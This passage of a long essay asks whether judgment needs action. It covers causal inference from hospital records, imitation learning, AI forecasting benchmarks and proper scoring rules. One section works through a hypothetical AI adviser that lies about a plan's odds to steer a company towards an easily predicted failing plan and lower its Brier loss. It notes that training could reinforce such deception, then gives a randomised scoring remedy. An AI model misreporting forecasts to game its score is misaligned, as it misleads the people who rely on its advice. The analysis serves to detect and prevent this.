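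If the hospital recorded severity, a watcher can make this correction without treating anyone. She weights the survival rate in each severity group by that group's share of all patients, which is one half. With the drug this gives 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%, and without it 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. So the drug would save between seven and eight more patients in every hundred. But she has to assume that nothing else affects both who gets the drug and who survives.

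If nobody recorded severity, she has only the bottom row. The same 67% and 82% could come from a hospital where the doctors ignored severity and the drug killed 15 patients in every hundred. Even with ten million more records of the same kind, she could not tell which hospital she was looking at. She could tell if the doctors tossed a coin for each patient to decide who got the drug. Of 1,000 patients given the drug this way, about 500 would be mild cases and 500 severe, and about 775 would survive, compared with about 700 of 1,000 patients not given it. The doctors could run this trial without recording severity, or even knowing that it mattered. Occasionally an accident allows a similar comparison. If the pharmacy ran out of the drug for a month, a watcher could compare that month's patients with the previous month's, as long as nothing else had changed.

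The doctors at this hospital were acting all along, and that did not protect them from being misled. A doctor who has given the drug mainly to severe cases for twenty years will remember many patients who took it and died. She knows more than someone who has read the bottom row, but only because she saw how ill each patient was, which a better record would also show. To learn about causes, people need treatment to be chosen independently of anything else that affects survival, which rarely happens in everyday practice.

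Because the hospital has no records of severity, someone has to intervene by tossing a coin to decide who gets the treatment. But a statistician who reads the results of the trial learns the same two numbers as the doctor who tossed the coin.

### Whether people learn more from their own interventions

A reader and an experimenter can learn different amounts from the same data. Lagnado and Sloman (2002) asked 33 students to work out what makes an imaginary rocket launch, or an imaginary perfume form. In one task the students watched 50 tests, and in another they set one of the two possible causes themselves in each test. In the rocket version, high temperature raised the pressure and high pressure launched the rocket. After only watching, students overwhelmingly chose a diagram in which temperature and pressure each caused the launch separately. After intervening, they chose the correct chain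 more often than any other diagram, though their choices overall did not differ significantly from guessing.

This doesn't show that acting itself helped, because the students who intervened also saw different things. If the rocket is left alone, the pressure is never high while the temperature is low. A student who set the pressure to high would see that combination about half the time. *The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2004) addressed this problem in four experiments. Interveners again chose the correct model more often than observers, and the second and third experiments ruled out differences in information as the explanation. The fourth supported an explanation based on timing. People who have just done something can assume that whatever changes next probably changed because of it. But telling a watcher what the experimenter set and when could give her most of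 this advantage.

A more direct test compares people who choose their own interventions with people who are shown exactly those interventions, but the results conflict. Sobel and Kushnir (2006), in *The importance of decision making in causal learning from interventions*, found that adults learned better from interventions they had chosen themselves than from another learner's. McCormack, Bramley and colleagues (2016), in *Children's use of interventions to learn causal structure*, found no clear benefit from choosing in children aged five to eight. The children had to decide whether one of three shapes on a box, shape A, turned both of the others directly or turned one that then turned the other. They could spin a shape, or lock one in place and spin another. For example, if A still turns C while B is locked, A does not turn C through B. The shapes all moved at the same moment, so the children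 could not use timing to find the answer.

Some children chose their own interventions, others were told to carry out the same interventions, and a third group watched an experimenter do so. When the correct answer was a chain, 55.7% of the children who chose got it right, compared with 48.6% of those who followed instructions and 45.7% of those who watched. When A turned both shapes directly, the figures were 75.7%, 80.0% and 65.7%, in the same order. None of the differences was statistically significant, but each group had only 70 children, so the study could easily have missed a real advantage of ten percentage points.

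McCormack and colleagues say their result agrees with Lagnado and Sloman's 2004 study, which Sobel and Sommerville (2010) cite as evidence that people learn better from their own actions. Both claims may be right, because Sobel and Sommerville are comparing people who act with people who see the same data without knowing which actions produced it, whereas the children who watched the experimenter did know.

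Among the children who chose their own interventions, those who chose more informative tests were more likely to identify the chain. Children who carried out or watched the same tests without choosing them did no better with informative tests than with poor ones. A good test seems to help most when the learner already has a question that it answers. A watcher may therefore need to know why someone ran an experiment as well as what happened. Scientific papers normally include the reason, but hospital records normally don't.

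Saito and Shimazaki (2014), in *Differences between Observation and Intervention in Causal Learning*, found a more specific advantage of acting. Twelve students decided on each of 40 trials whether to fire a missile at a tank crossing a minefield, and another twelve each watched the trials of one of these students. Both groups judged about equally well how often the missile destroyed the tank, but the watchers were less accurate about the mines, whose effect can be judged only from trials where nobody fired. Perhaps the students who could fire sometimes held back to see what the mines would do, and so paid more attention to the result. A second experiment suggested that the advantage was real but might be limited to weak causes.

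These were short tasks with students and children, so they provide little evidence about twenty years on the job. Still, the advantage of acting over watching the same actions looks fairly small. The error in the hospital was much larger, since it made a drug that saves lives seem to increase deaths, and it happened because there was no experiment to watch.

### Learning to experiment from a record

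No collection of experiments covers every question, so a judge who relies on records will eventually need a new experiment. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asked whether a system could learn how to experiment by studying experiments run by others. They trained it on recordings of an expert program working with five variables whose effects on one another changed in every episode. The expert first set each variable in turn to see which others changed, then used the results to make a particular variable as large as possible. The system learned to predict the expert's actions and took no actions of its own during training.

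In the recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the system act in new episodes where its goal was to raise E and the strongest influence on E ran through D. It ran the experiments, used the connection it had never seen, and scored close to the maximum. Its choices matched the expert's method better than they matched simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating whatever had previously given the highest value. In a version with ten variables and a cue about which five mattered, it experimented on the correct five even when it had never seen that set.

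The system needed to be able to intervene when tested, because observing the new variables was not enough. It also learned from recordings that were full of interventions. Lampinen and colleagues point out that experimental data in a scientific paper still come from interventions, even for someone who only reads the paper. They also gave Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, four worked examples of a puzzle in which it had to find out whether colour, shape or texture mattered. Chinchilla could then solve puzzles whose answer was a property that had never been the answer in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

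On this evidence, the well-read adviser at the fire could learn from reports how to investigate a floor. To learn about this particular floor, it would still need someone to strike it with a tool and describe what happened. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, which they note is often more efficient. Their variables were also fewer and more clearly defined than those in a burning house.

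The 2023 results are hard to update, because developers no longer train their strongest systems on the human record alone. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, report that systems that write code have increasingly learned by running it and observing the result. They also describe AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then produced another hundred million by trial and error with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that practice can add a great deal to what a system learns from a record. But we can't tell from a system trained both ways how well it would have done with the record alone.

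### When a small mistake leads somewhere new

A program that closely imitates an expert can still do much worse than the expert. Suppose it learns to drive from recordings of an excellent driver who always stays in the middle of the lane. Even with thousands of examples, the recordings never show how to get back from the edge. When the program drifts slightly, it sees the road from a position that wasn't in the recordings, so its next action is likely to be worse, and the car drifts further.

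Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Let ε be the average rate at which the copy departs from the expert in situations the expert meets, let T be the number of steps, and let each bad step add a penalty of at most 1. The copy's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as εT². T is squared because the copy might go wrong at any of T steps, and each error can spoil up to T steps.

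With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, εT² is 0.01 × 100² = 100, so the formula allows all 100 steps to be bad in the worst case. A copy that always got the first step wrong and made no other mistakes would have an average error rate of 1%, but could still be off the road for the whole journey. If mistakes are equally likely at every step and the copy never recovers from one, about 37 of the 100 steps will be bad on average. If it always recovers immediately, the average is one.

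The usual remedy is to let the copy drive and have the expert correct it. In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger, in which the expert says what he would have done in each situation the copy got into. The trainers add these answers to the training data, let the copy drive again, and repeat. The copy now learns about the situations its own mistakes produce, and the extra error grows roughly as εT, which is 1 in the example. This holds only if a competent driver could easily recover from a single mistake, which is true of a slight drift but not of driving off a bridge.

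An adviser can have the same problem even though other people carry out its advice. Its errors can't build up if it gives only one recommendation about a situation that experts often face. But if it guides a patient's treatment through a hundred decisions and the doctors always follow it, the patient's condition at the fiftieth decision will depend on the previous 49 recommendations. The remedy is also available to an adviser, because an experienced doctor can review the cases that its earlier advice led to and say what she would do next. Simulated patients may be good enough for some of this work. The learner's choices have to affect what comes next, but the learner doesn't have to carry them out itself.

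More recent work suggests that copying is less fragile than this implies. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) assumes that the learner can represent the expert's way of deciding exactly, and that its training heavily penalises giving a low probability to what the expert did. Under these conditions, the loss from copying need only grow in proportion to the number of steps, as with interactive correction, and interaction can't improve on this without further assumptions. The analysis uses the chance that the copy departs from the expert at any point in a run, which more recordings can reduce. If that chance is 1% over a run of 100 steps, the expected loss is at most one step's worth, even if every departure ruins the entire run.

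The assumption about the learner matters a lot for practical judgment. The commander at the plastics factory ordered his men off the roof because of how it felt under his feet. If the recordings include his order and the colour of the smoke but not that feeling, no learner can represent how he decided, however many recordings it has. So the result supports copying mainly where the record includes what the expert responded to.

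### Seeing every result or only one

A learner's need for trials also depends on whether it sees the results of options it didn't choose. Someone who picks shares can look up the next day's price of every share, including the ones she didn't buy. She can therefore test a hundred strategies on paper, and if her purchases are too small to move the market, buying a share teaches her nothing about its price she couldn't have read in the newspaper. But a doctor who gives a patient one of ten treatments never sees how that patient would have done on the other nine.

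If a learner could see how all ten treatments would work on each patient, 1,000 patients would provide 10,000 results, or 1,000 for each treatment. When the learner sees only the result of the treatment chosen, the same patients provide 1,000 results in total, and the learner has to decide how to divide the patients among the treatments. To avoid the hot stove effect, a doctor sometimes has to give a treatment that currently looks worse because she would learn more from its result. Machine learning researchers call this exploration, and a learner who sees every result has no reason to do it.

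A judge can learn some of this from other people's choices. If different doctors prefer different treatments, a reader of their records can see results for all ten, although he has to ask why each patient got the treatment she did. But if nobody has used the tenth treatment, the records contain no results for it, just as a firm's files don't show how rejected applicants would have performed. Someone then has to try the treatment. An adviser could recommend the trial and learn from the result, but more reading can't replace the trial.

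### The case for an era of experience

Silver and Sutton make the strongest recent case that AI systems need to act. Both are prominent researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it according to the reward they bring. They argue that AI has nearly used up the high-quality human data that could still improve it, and that imitating people can't produce discoveries no person has made. They expect future systems to learn mostly from their own experience as they act in the world and pursue long-term goals over months or years.

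Silver and Sutton want rewards to be based on what happens after a system acts, such as exam results for a language tutor or measured carbon dioxide for a system working on global warming. Developers often rely instead on experts, who rate an answer before anyone has tried it. Silver and Sutton think this limits performance, since the system can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Without contact with reality, they write, a system will become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". A system trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. People got beyond each earlier way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and changing their minds.

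The point about raters seems right, but it is an argument for feedback on outcomes, and in several of the paper's examples the assistant only advises while people do the acting. In one, an assistant suggests a cake recipe, and the user bakes it and reports whether it was tasty. In another, the user reports how bad a headache is, and the assistant uses this to improve its recommendations about medication. The history of science doesn't settle whether a judge must act either. Kepler worked out the orbit of Mars largely from Tycho Brahe's observations, and neither of them could experiment on the planets. Somebody had to observe the world in a new way, but it didn't have to be the person who revised the theory.

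The main advantage of acting is that a system can gain much more experience. AlphaProof produced a hundred million proofs, far more than the number of treatments a hospital could try on an adviser's behalf. A system that acts freely may also try things that people would dismiss. Silver and Sutton mention AlphaZero, which found new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. But these successes come from games and mathematics, where the system's moves affect nothing beyond the board or the proof checker, so they are weak evidence that a system must act in the wider world. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind did not progress from simulations with exact rewards to open-ended problems. They predict that today's methods can.

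Silver has since started a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue a more extreme version of the idea. Huang and Lin, whose firm is investing in the company, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it aims to build a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, with no pre-training. If it succeeds, it will show that a system can do without human records, but not that a system with human records also needs to act.

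### Whether a system that never acts can learn causes

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes developing AI in nearly the opposite direction. Its "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities, but would have no goals to pursue in the world. Critics object that such a system could never learn causes, only conditional probabilities. From the hospital's records, it would learn that the probability of survival given the drug is 67%, and more records would make it more certain of that figure but no closer to 77.5%. At best, the critics say, it would organise causal claims that people had already written down. Pearl argues similarly, in a passage that Lampinen and colleagues quote, that a machine learning system that refers to nothing outside its data can't get beyond associations.

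The objection applies to data from passive observation alone, but libraries also contain the results of many experiments. If the hospital runs its trial and publishes the result, the system can estimate the probability that a patient survives given that a coin flip assigned them the drug. This is an ordinary conditional probability, about 77.5%. So a system that tracks how patients came to receive each treatment can express causal knowledge as a conditional probability, which the critics say is impossible. The system does need records of how each treatment was chosen, and it needs to learn that trials are a better guide than passive observations are to what will happen when doctors adopt the drug. People learn both from reading.

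Recorded experiments don't help with questions that nobody has tested. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can use its predictions to design experiments for these questions, without needing reinforcement learning agents. One way is to work out what each theory predicts for each possible study, then choose a study for which the predictions differ. Suppose the system has data from only the bottom row of the hospital's table and assigns equal probability to two theories.

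| Theory | Survival in more hospital records (drug / no drug) | Survival in a randomised trial (drug / no drug) |
|---|---|---|
| The drug helps, and doctors give it mainly to severe cases | 67% / 82% | 77.5% / 70% |
| The drug harms, and doctors ignore severity | 67% / 82% | 67% / 82% |

Collecting more records would not help show which theory is right, because both predict the same result. A trial with 100 patients in each group would usually be enough to tell them apart. The system can recommend the trial without having treated anyone. The doctors can decide whether it is ethical and run it, and the system can then revise its probabilities. McCormack and colleagues used a similar calculation to score the children's interventions, giving higher scores to those that should reduce uncertainty more.

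A system can learn causes without acting if people run experiments for it, but it can then learn only from the experiments they agree to run. This arrangement also makes the boundary between advising and acting less clear. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could turn their system into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal and feeding back the result of each action. A long series of experiments partly resembles this, although its purpose is to find something out and people decide on each step. Whether it makes the system an agent may therefore depend on the details of the design.

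How much more slowly a system learns when it cannot act on its own depends on the subject. If a trial measures whether patients are alive after a year, a system that could prescribe the drug itself would still have to wait the year, and would learn hardly any sooner. If the experiment is code that runs in a second, waiting for a person to approve each run could make learning thousands of times slower.

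## Forecasting as judgment trained by feedback without action

Forecasters can get feedback on their judgment without acting. Someone who forecasts in March whether a government will fall by June only has to wait to find out if she was right. Her forecast doesn't influence the result, except in unusual cases such as a public warning that starts a bank run. Forecasters' records therefore show how good a person's judgment can become with feedback but without action. Psychologists have studied this in people since the 1980s, and researchers now study it in AI systems too.

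### How to score a forecast

The most common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. A forecast of 0.8 costs (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. (Some researchers add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every score.)

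A forecaster who wants a low score should say what she really thinks. If she believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*, her expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term depends only on how uncertain she is about the event, so her report can't change it. The term (p − q)² is zero only if she reports her real belief. For example, if she believes the probability is 0.8 and reports that, she expects to lose 0.16. If she exaggerates to 1 or cautiously says 0.6, she expects to lose 0.20.

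Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper, and some sensible-looking rules lack it. Suppose the penalty for a forecast were the distance between the probability and the outcome, without squaring. Someone who believes the probability is 0.8 and reports p would then expect a penalty of 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.8 − 0.6p. This is lowest when p is 1, so she would do best by claiming to be certain.

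A low Brier score requires more than calibration. In a tournament that Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, ran in early 2026, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as "no". Someone who gave every event a 33% chance would have been perfectly calibrated but would have scored about 0.22, barely better than the 0.25 she would have scored by always saying 50%. To do much better, she would have had to tell which events were going to happen.

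### What keeping score showed about political experts

Political experts rarely get clear feedback, because they can usually explain away a vague prediction that fails. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made their predictions precise enough to score. From the 1980s to 2003 he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics. They typically divided 100% between three possibilities, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that on average they did little or no better than if they had given each possibility an equal chance, and worse than simple rules that projected recent trends.

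Experts' forecasts were about as accurate outside their own fields as within them, and years in the job, work on policy and access to classified information hardly mattered. A habit of drawing on many ideas and revising them, rather than explaining everything by one big theory, helped more. *AIA Forecaster (2025)*, a technical report on an AI forecasting system, likewise notes that experts are often poor forecasters in their own subjects.

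Some of these experts had helped make policy, so the study is further evidence that acting does not by itself produce good judgment. But it leaves open why they did badly. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the events, or perhaps the experts could have learned to predict them if someone had been scoring their forecasts all along.

The Good Judgment Project provided some evidence for the second explanation. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues ran it from 2011 to 2015 as part of a tournament funded by the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of events that would be settled within months, and updated their estimates as news came in. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. Mellers and colleagues (2014) found in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical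 Forecasting Tournament* that both training and working in teams made forecasts more accurate.

The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, and to average several estimates when they had them. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) found that less than an hour of it improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. Forecasters who practised more also did better, but practice was not randomly assigned, and keener people may have both practised more and learned faster.

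After the first year, the researchers put the 2% of forecasters with the best scores into elite teams and called them superforecasters. If these people had mostly been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average, but they stayed well ahead over the next two years. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Some of this advantage probably came from having better teammates.

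Most superforecasters were amateurs with no part in the events they forecast. So people can become good at this kind of judgment without acting or having professional experience of the subject. It is less clear how much they learned from their scores, because the researchers scored everyone and had no comparison group that forecast for years without learning how accurate its forecasts were.

### AI forecasters against the best people

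In both of these studies, people made their forecasts before the events happened, so they couldn't have known the answers. Tests of AI systems on past events lack this safeguard, because a language model may have read about the outcome during training or may find it while searching the web. *ForecastBench (2024)*, a continually updated test of AI forecasting, avoids this problem by using only questions that are still unresolved when a system submits its answers.

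Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and often concern one-off political events. Others are generated automatically from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models (2025)*, the researchers used 200 questions for the human comparison and gave each person a random 20. The superforecasters clearly beat every AI system in that first round.

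The gap has since closed quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081. The institute's later analysis, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the difference at 0.017 and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. AI seems to have caught up sooner. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, where an AI's ability to process large amounts of data should help it least.

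"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the data do not show a clear difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from those current systems answer. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

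Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* collects further objections from superforecasters. They say that many of the benchmark's questions are about weather, sports and finance, where access to data matters more than judgment. They also say that because researchers test several systems every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in whether these systems beat them, but the objections seem fair.

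Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by giving people and AI systems the same questions at about the same time. Its tournament in early 2026 compared ten professional forecasters with ten AI systems on 99 questions. Metaculus chose the systems by their results on other questions, so luck on these 99 could not affect the selection. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The AI systems had only the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

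The score for a yes-or-no question was 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the AI team gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team averaged −20.03, typically giving the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. In early 2026 it averaged −1.25, or about 1% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals were still slightly ahead, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Nine of the ten professionals individually scored higher than every AI system.

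In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would outperform its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027. On September 5th an AI won one of the platform's seasonal Metaculus Cups for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. However, the people in the Cup are not necessarily the best human forecasters, and its questions cover only four months. These results suggest that the best AI systems roughly match the best people on questions that resolve within months, but they do not show that AI is better, and they provide little evidence about forecasts over several years.

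AI forecasting systems have never lived through a political crisis or managed anything. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster writes that he used to think this would hold them back, because people pick up an unspoken sense of how things tend to go just from living. He still thinks AI judgment is generally worse in this respect, but he now believes that human forecasters often rely on that sense because a proper analysis would take too long, and that AI systems can do the analysis. For one question, a system from the company Preseen read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files. He works with Preseen, which gives him a closer view than most people have but also a reason to be impressed.

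As a substitute for experience, forecasting depends on the past being a good guide. Good forecasters usually start from the historical frequency of similar events and adjust it slightly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, this method has failed for AI progress, which both human and AI forecasters have underestimated year after year. Some experts interviewed there think these underestimates may be a single run of related errors, while others suspect the method doesn't suit the subject. More practice on ordinary political questions would not obviously help with either problem.

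### Training on questions that are already resolved

An AI system can also practise on old questions, as long as it doesn't know the answers. *FutureWorld (2026)*, a paper about training forecasting systems, describes a 2025 experiment by Turtel and colleagues. They trained a fairly small language model, with 14 billion parameters, on 110,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, the model read a fixed set of information and gave a probability. Training then made forecasts with low Brier losses more likely, and the model's accuracy improved substantially. Jeen and colleagues used a similar reward to train a model with 120 billion parameters on about 10,000 resolved questions, and also reported a notable improvement.

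Although both experiments used reinforcement learning, the models only assigned probabilities to events that had already happened. They learned about their own judgments by trial and error, without acting in the world. A person making one forecast a day would need about 300 years to get through 110,000 questions.

The fixed set of information kept Turtel's model from searching for the answer. This protects the test only if nothing in the set was written after the forecast date and the model's original training data also stopped before the event. Both conditions are easy to get wrong. A web page with an old date may have been updated since, and an article about the background to an election may mention who won. If later information gets in, the model learns to spot clues to the outcome and seems much better at forecasting than it is.

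Because the set was fixed, the model also never learned what to look up. Knowing what to look up is part of judgment, as the commander showed when he climbed onto the factory roof to check it. *FutureWorld* notes that earlier systems didn't combine training on real outcomes, searching for information and a live stream of questions. Live questions have no answers to leak, but the system has to wait for the events, so feedback comes much more slowly. Searching is an action in a weak sense, since the system chooses what it sees, but it doesn't change whether the event happens.

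AI developers can reuse old questions to test a forecasting system. Hindustan Times describes how they can wipe the system's memory, give it a snapshot of past data, change its instructions, and see how its forecast of the same event would have changed. A person who knows how an election turned out can't forget the result, and hindsight will make it seem more predictable than it was. An AI system can therefore get much more out of a good historical record than a person can, provided the record accurately shows what people knew at the time.

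### From forecasts to advice

Advisers have to answer conditional questions about what would happen under each of several options, whereas forecasters usually say what will happen. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Experts the author spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. The institute was preparing a better test.

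Even a perfect answer to a conditional question may be the wrong basis for a decision. If someone asks whether the economy will be weak if the opposition wins the next election, the answer may be yes only because voters turn against governments in bad times. The weak economy would then help cause the victory. The same problem arose in the hospital, where doctors gave the drug mainly to patients who were already more likely to die.

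One possible solution is to forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in who wins the election. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a team of people but not for an AI system. But as with the hospital's records, the comparison fails if an important circumstance is missing, and the answer is hard to check because nobody can rerun an election. The institute is therefore testing forecasts on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see the effect.

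### When nobody tests the rejected option

Even an adviser that knows how likely each option is to succeed may do better by lying if people score it only on the option they choose. Suppose a company is choosing between two plans, and the adviser knows that plan A would succeed with probability 0.6 and plan B with probability 0.05. The company will choose whichever plan the adviser rates higher, then give the adviser a Brier score for its forecast about that plan.

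If the adviser is honest, the company chooses A, and the adviser's expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it says that A has only a 1% chance and tells the truth about B, the company chooses B, and the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The adviser therefore scores better by steering the company towards a plan that will almost certainly fail. The company never tries A, so nobody discovers the lie, and the adviser's record will look excellent because B usually fails, as it said B probably would.

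The Brier score is strictly proper, but its guarantee of honesty assumes that someone will observe the outcome whatever the forecaster says. Here the adviser's report determines which plan's outcome anyone observes, so the adviser prefers the plan whose result is easier to predict, regardless of which plan is better for the company. If B were instead 95% likely to succeed, the same preference would do no harm.

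Such deception could arise without anyone intending it. If developers trained a system by scoring only the results of decisions that followed its advice, training could reinforce deceptive reports like this one because they led to lower losses. Turtel's training questions did not create this incentive, because the model's answers could not affect which events had happened.

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, describe a similar problem when a manager rewards experts for improving on existing forecasts. The manager is hiring one of two developers. Current forecasts give A a 60% chance of finishing the project on time and B an 80% chance. An expert knows that A's chance is really 70% and B's is 80%. If she says so, the manager still hires B and she earns nothing, because she improved only the forecast about A. So she has a reason to pretend that B is incompetent.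 If she gets B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A, and she is rewarded for improving A's forecast.

### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues' solution requires the decision maker to give every option some chance of being chosen, and to divide the score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. If an option with a 10% chance of being chosen is chosen, the score for the forecast about it is therefore multiplied by ten.

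Suppose the company in the example now chooses the better-looking plan 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time. The adviser's expected loss depends on how the company scores the adviser.

| How the company chooses and scores | Honest report | A called 1% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Always the better-looking plan, ordinary score | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Better-looking plan 90% of the time, ordinary score | 0.22 | 0.10 |
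| Better-looking plan 90% of the time, score divided by the probability | 0.29 | 0.64 |

Choosing at random isn't enough to remove the incentive to lie, because the company would try A and discover the lie too rarely to outweigh the benefit of usually being scored on B. Dividing the adviser's loss on an option by the probability that the company would choose that option fixes this. If the adviser lies and the company happens to try A, which succeeds, the adviser loses 0.99² ÷ 0.1, or about 9.8, instead of 0.98.

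The method works because the weight on each plan's loss cancels out the plan's probability of being chosen. If a plan has a 10% chance of being chosen, its loss is multiplied by ten when it is chosen, so on average it adds its ordinary expected loss to the total. The total is therefore the sum of the expected losses for both plans, 0.24 + 0.0475 = 0.2875. The adviser can't change this sum by influencing the choice, and it does best on each plan by reporting honestly.

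Chen and colleagues also prove that no scoring rule can guarantee strict honesty if some option has no chance of being chosen. Two advisers who disagree only about that option would expect the same score from any given report, because the scorer will never see the outcome on which they disagree. No rule can therefore make each of them strictly prefer their own honest report to the other's.

To keep the adviser honest, the company must sometimes choose the worse-looking plan, which lowers its chance of success in the example from 60% to 54.5%. Trying that plan only 1% of the time raises the chance to about 59.5%, but the company must then multiply the plan's score by 100. An honest adviser who gave B a 5% chance would lose about 90 if the company tried B and it succeeded. Honest reporting still minimizes the expected loss, but a risk-averse adviser might distort its forecasts to avoid such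 a large loss. If the decision maker pays experts according to their scores, the largest possible payment grows without limit as the smallest probability of trying a plan approaches zero.

Some decisions are too dangerous to make at random, even rarely, just to keep an adviser honest. A commander can't send even one crew in a hundred across a floor that will probably collapse. A hospital could rule out dangerous treatments first and choose at random among the rest, which is close to what it does in a trial. But it would have to rule them out without relying on the adviser's forecasts. Otherwise the adviser could lie about a good treatment and avoid being caught by making the treatment sound too dangerous to try.

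An adviser that cares about telling the truth and not about its score has no reason to lie. But like the hiring manager, it never sees how the rejected options would have turned out, and trying each option occasionally would help with that too. So action is needed again when forecasting turns into advice, although the people who receive the advice can be the ones who act.

A decision maker who only wants to know what to do can use a simpler arrangement. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues consider asking a single expert to recommend an option and rewarding the expert in line with the decision maker's interests. If the company gives its adviser a point whenever the chosen plan succeeds, the adviser expects 0.6 points for recommending A and 0.05 for recommending B, so it recommends A without anyone having to try B. But the company doesn't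 learn how likely either plan was to succeed, and the adviser now has a stake in the result.

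## How well AI systems judge professional cases they have never worked on

Forecasters only have to say what will happen, but doctors and town planners also have to say what to do, which people usually learn over a career. AI systems have never held a job in these fields, but researchers have now given them many cases from medicine and planning, and some small businesses to run. If a system did as well as experienced professionals, this would be strong evidence that judgment doesn't need a career of practice. If it did worse, this would be weaker evidence that judgment does need one, because the system might know too little or the test might be poor.

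### A planning exam and a claim about practical wisdom

Planning scholars often say that their profession depends on *phronesis*. In *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether language models have it. They gave 25 models 405 questions about planning in China and 405 about planning in the United States, based on university courses and licensing exam material. The paper appeared in June 2026, but 22 of the models were fairly small ones that anyone can download, and the other three (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) were cheap models from 2024 and 2025. An AI judge marked the answers to the simpler questions, and five planning academics and practitioners assessed the answers to the harder ones. The study reports no scores for human planners.

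| Level | What the model had to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Choose the correct statement | 89.6% |
| Understand | Choose every correct statement | 55.3% |
| Apply | Work through a planning problem | 76.2% |
| Analyze | Say whether a claim is true | 81.8% |
| Evaluate | Supply a missing term | 37.9% |

Deng and colleagues are most struck by the low score for understanding. They think even simple planning concepts depend on local institutions, which models know only superficially. But the format of the questions could explain much of the pattern. Someone who guesses will get about half of the true-or-false questions right, but will find the right combination only about one time in 15 when one or more of four statements may be correct. Deng and colleagues report that the pattern remained after they allowed for experts' ratings of difficulty, but an expert who knows the answer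 may not consider how easy it is to guess.

The last row matters most here, because Deng and colleagues say that these questions test *phronesis* most directly. Their example describes a city with several loosely connected centres, and the model has to name the "multiple nuclei model". A student with no planning experience could have memorised this term, and a good planner could have forgotten it. The questions on planning practice are a little more relevant. Models averaged 65.6% on them, compared with 69.3% on the best of the other three subjects. We would expect a larger gap if lack of experience were a serious handicap on this exam.

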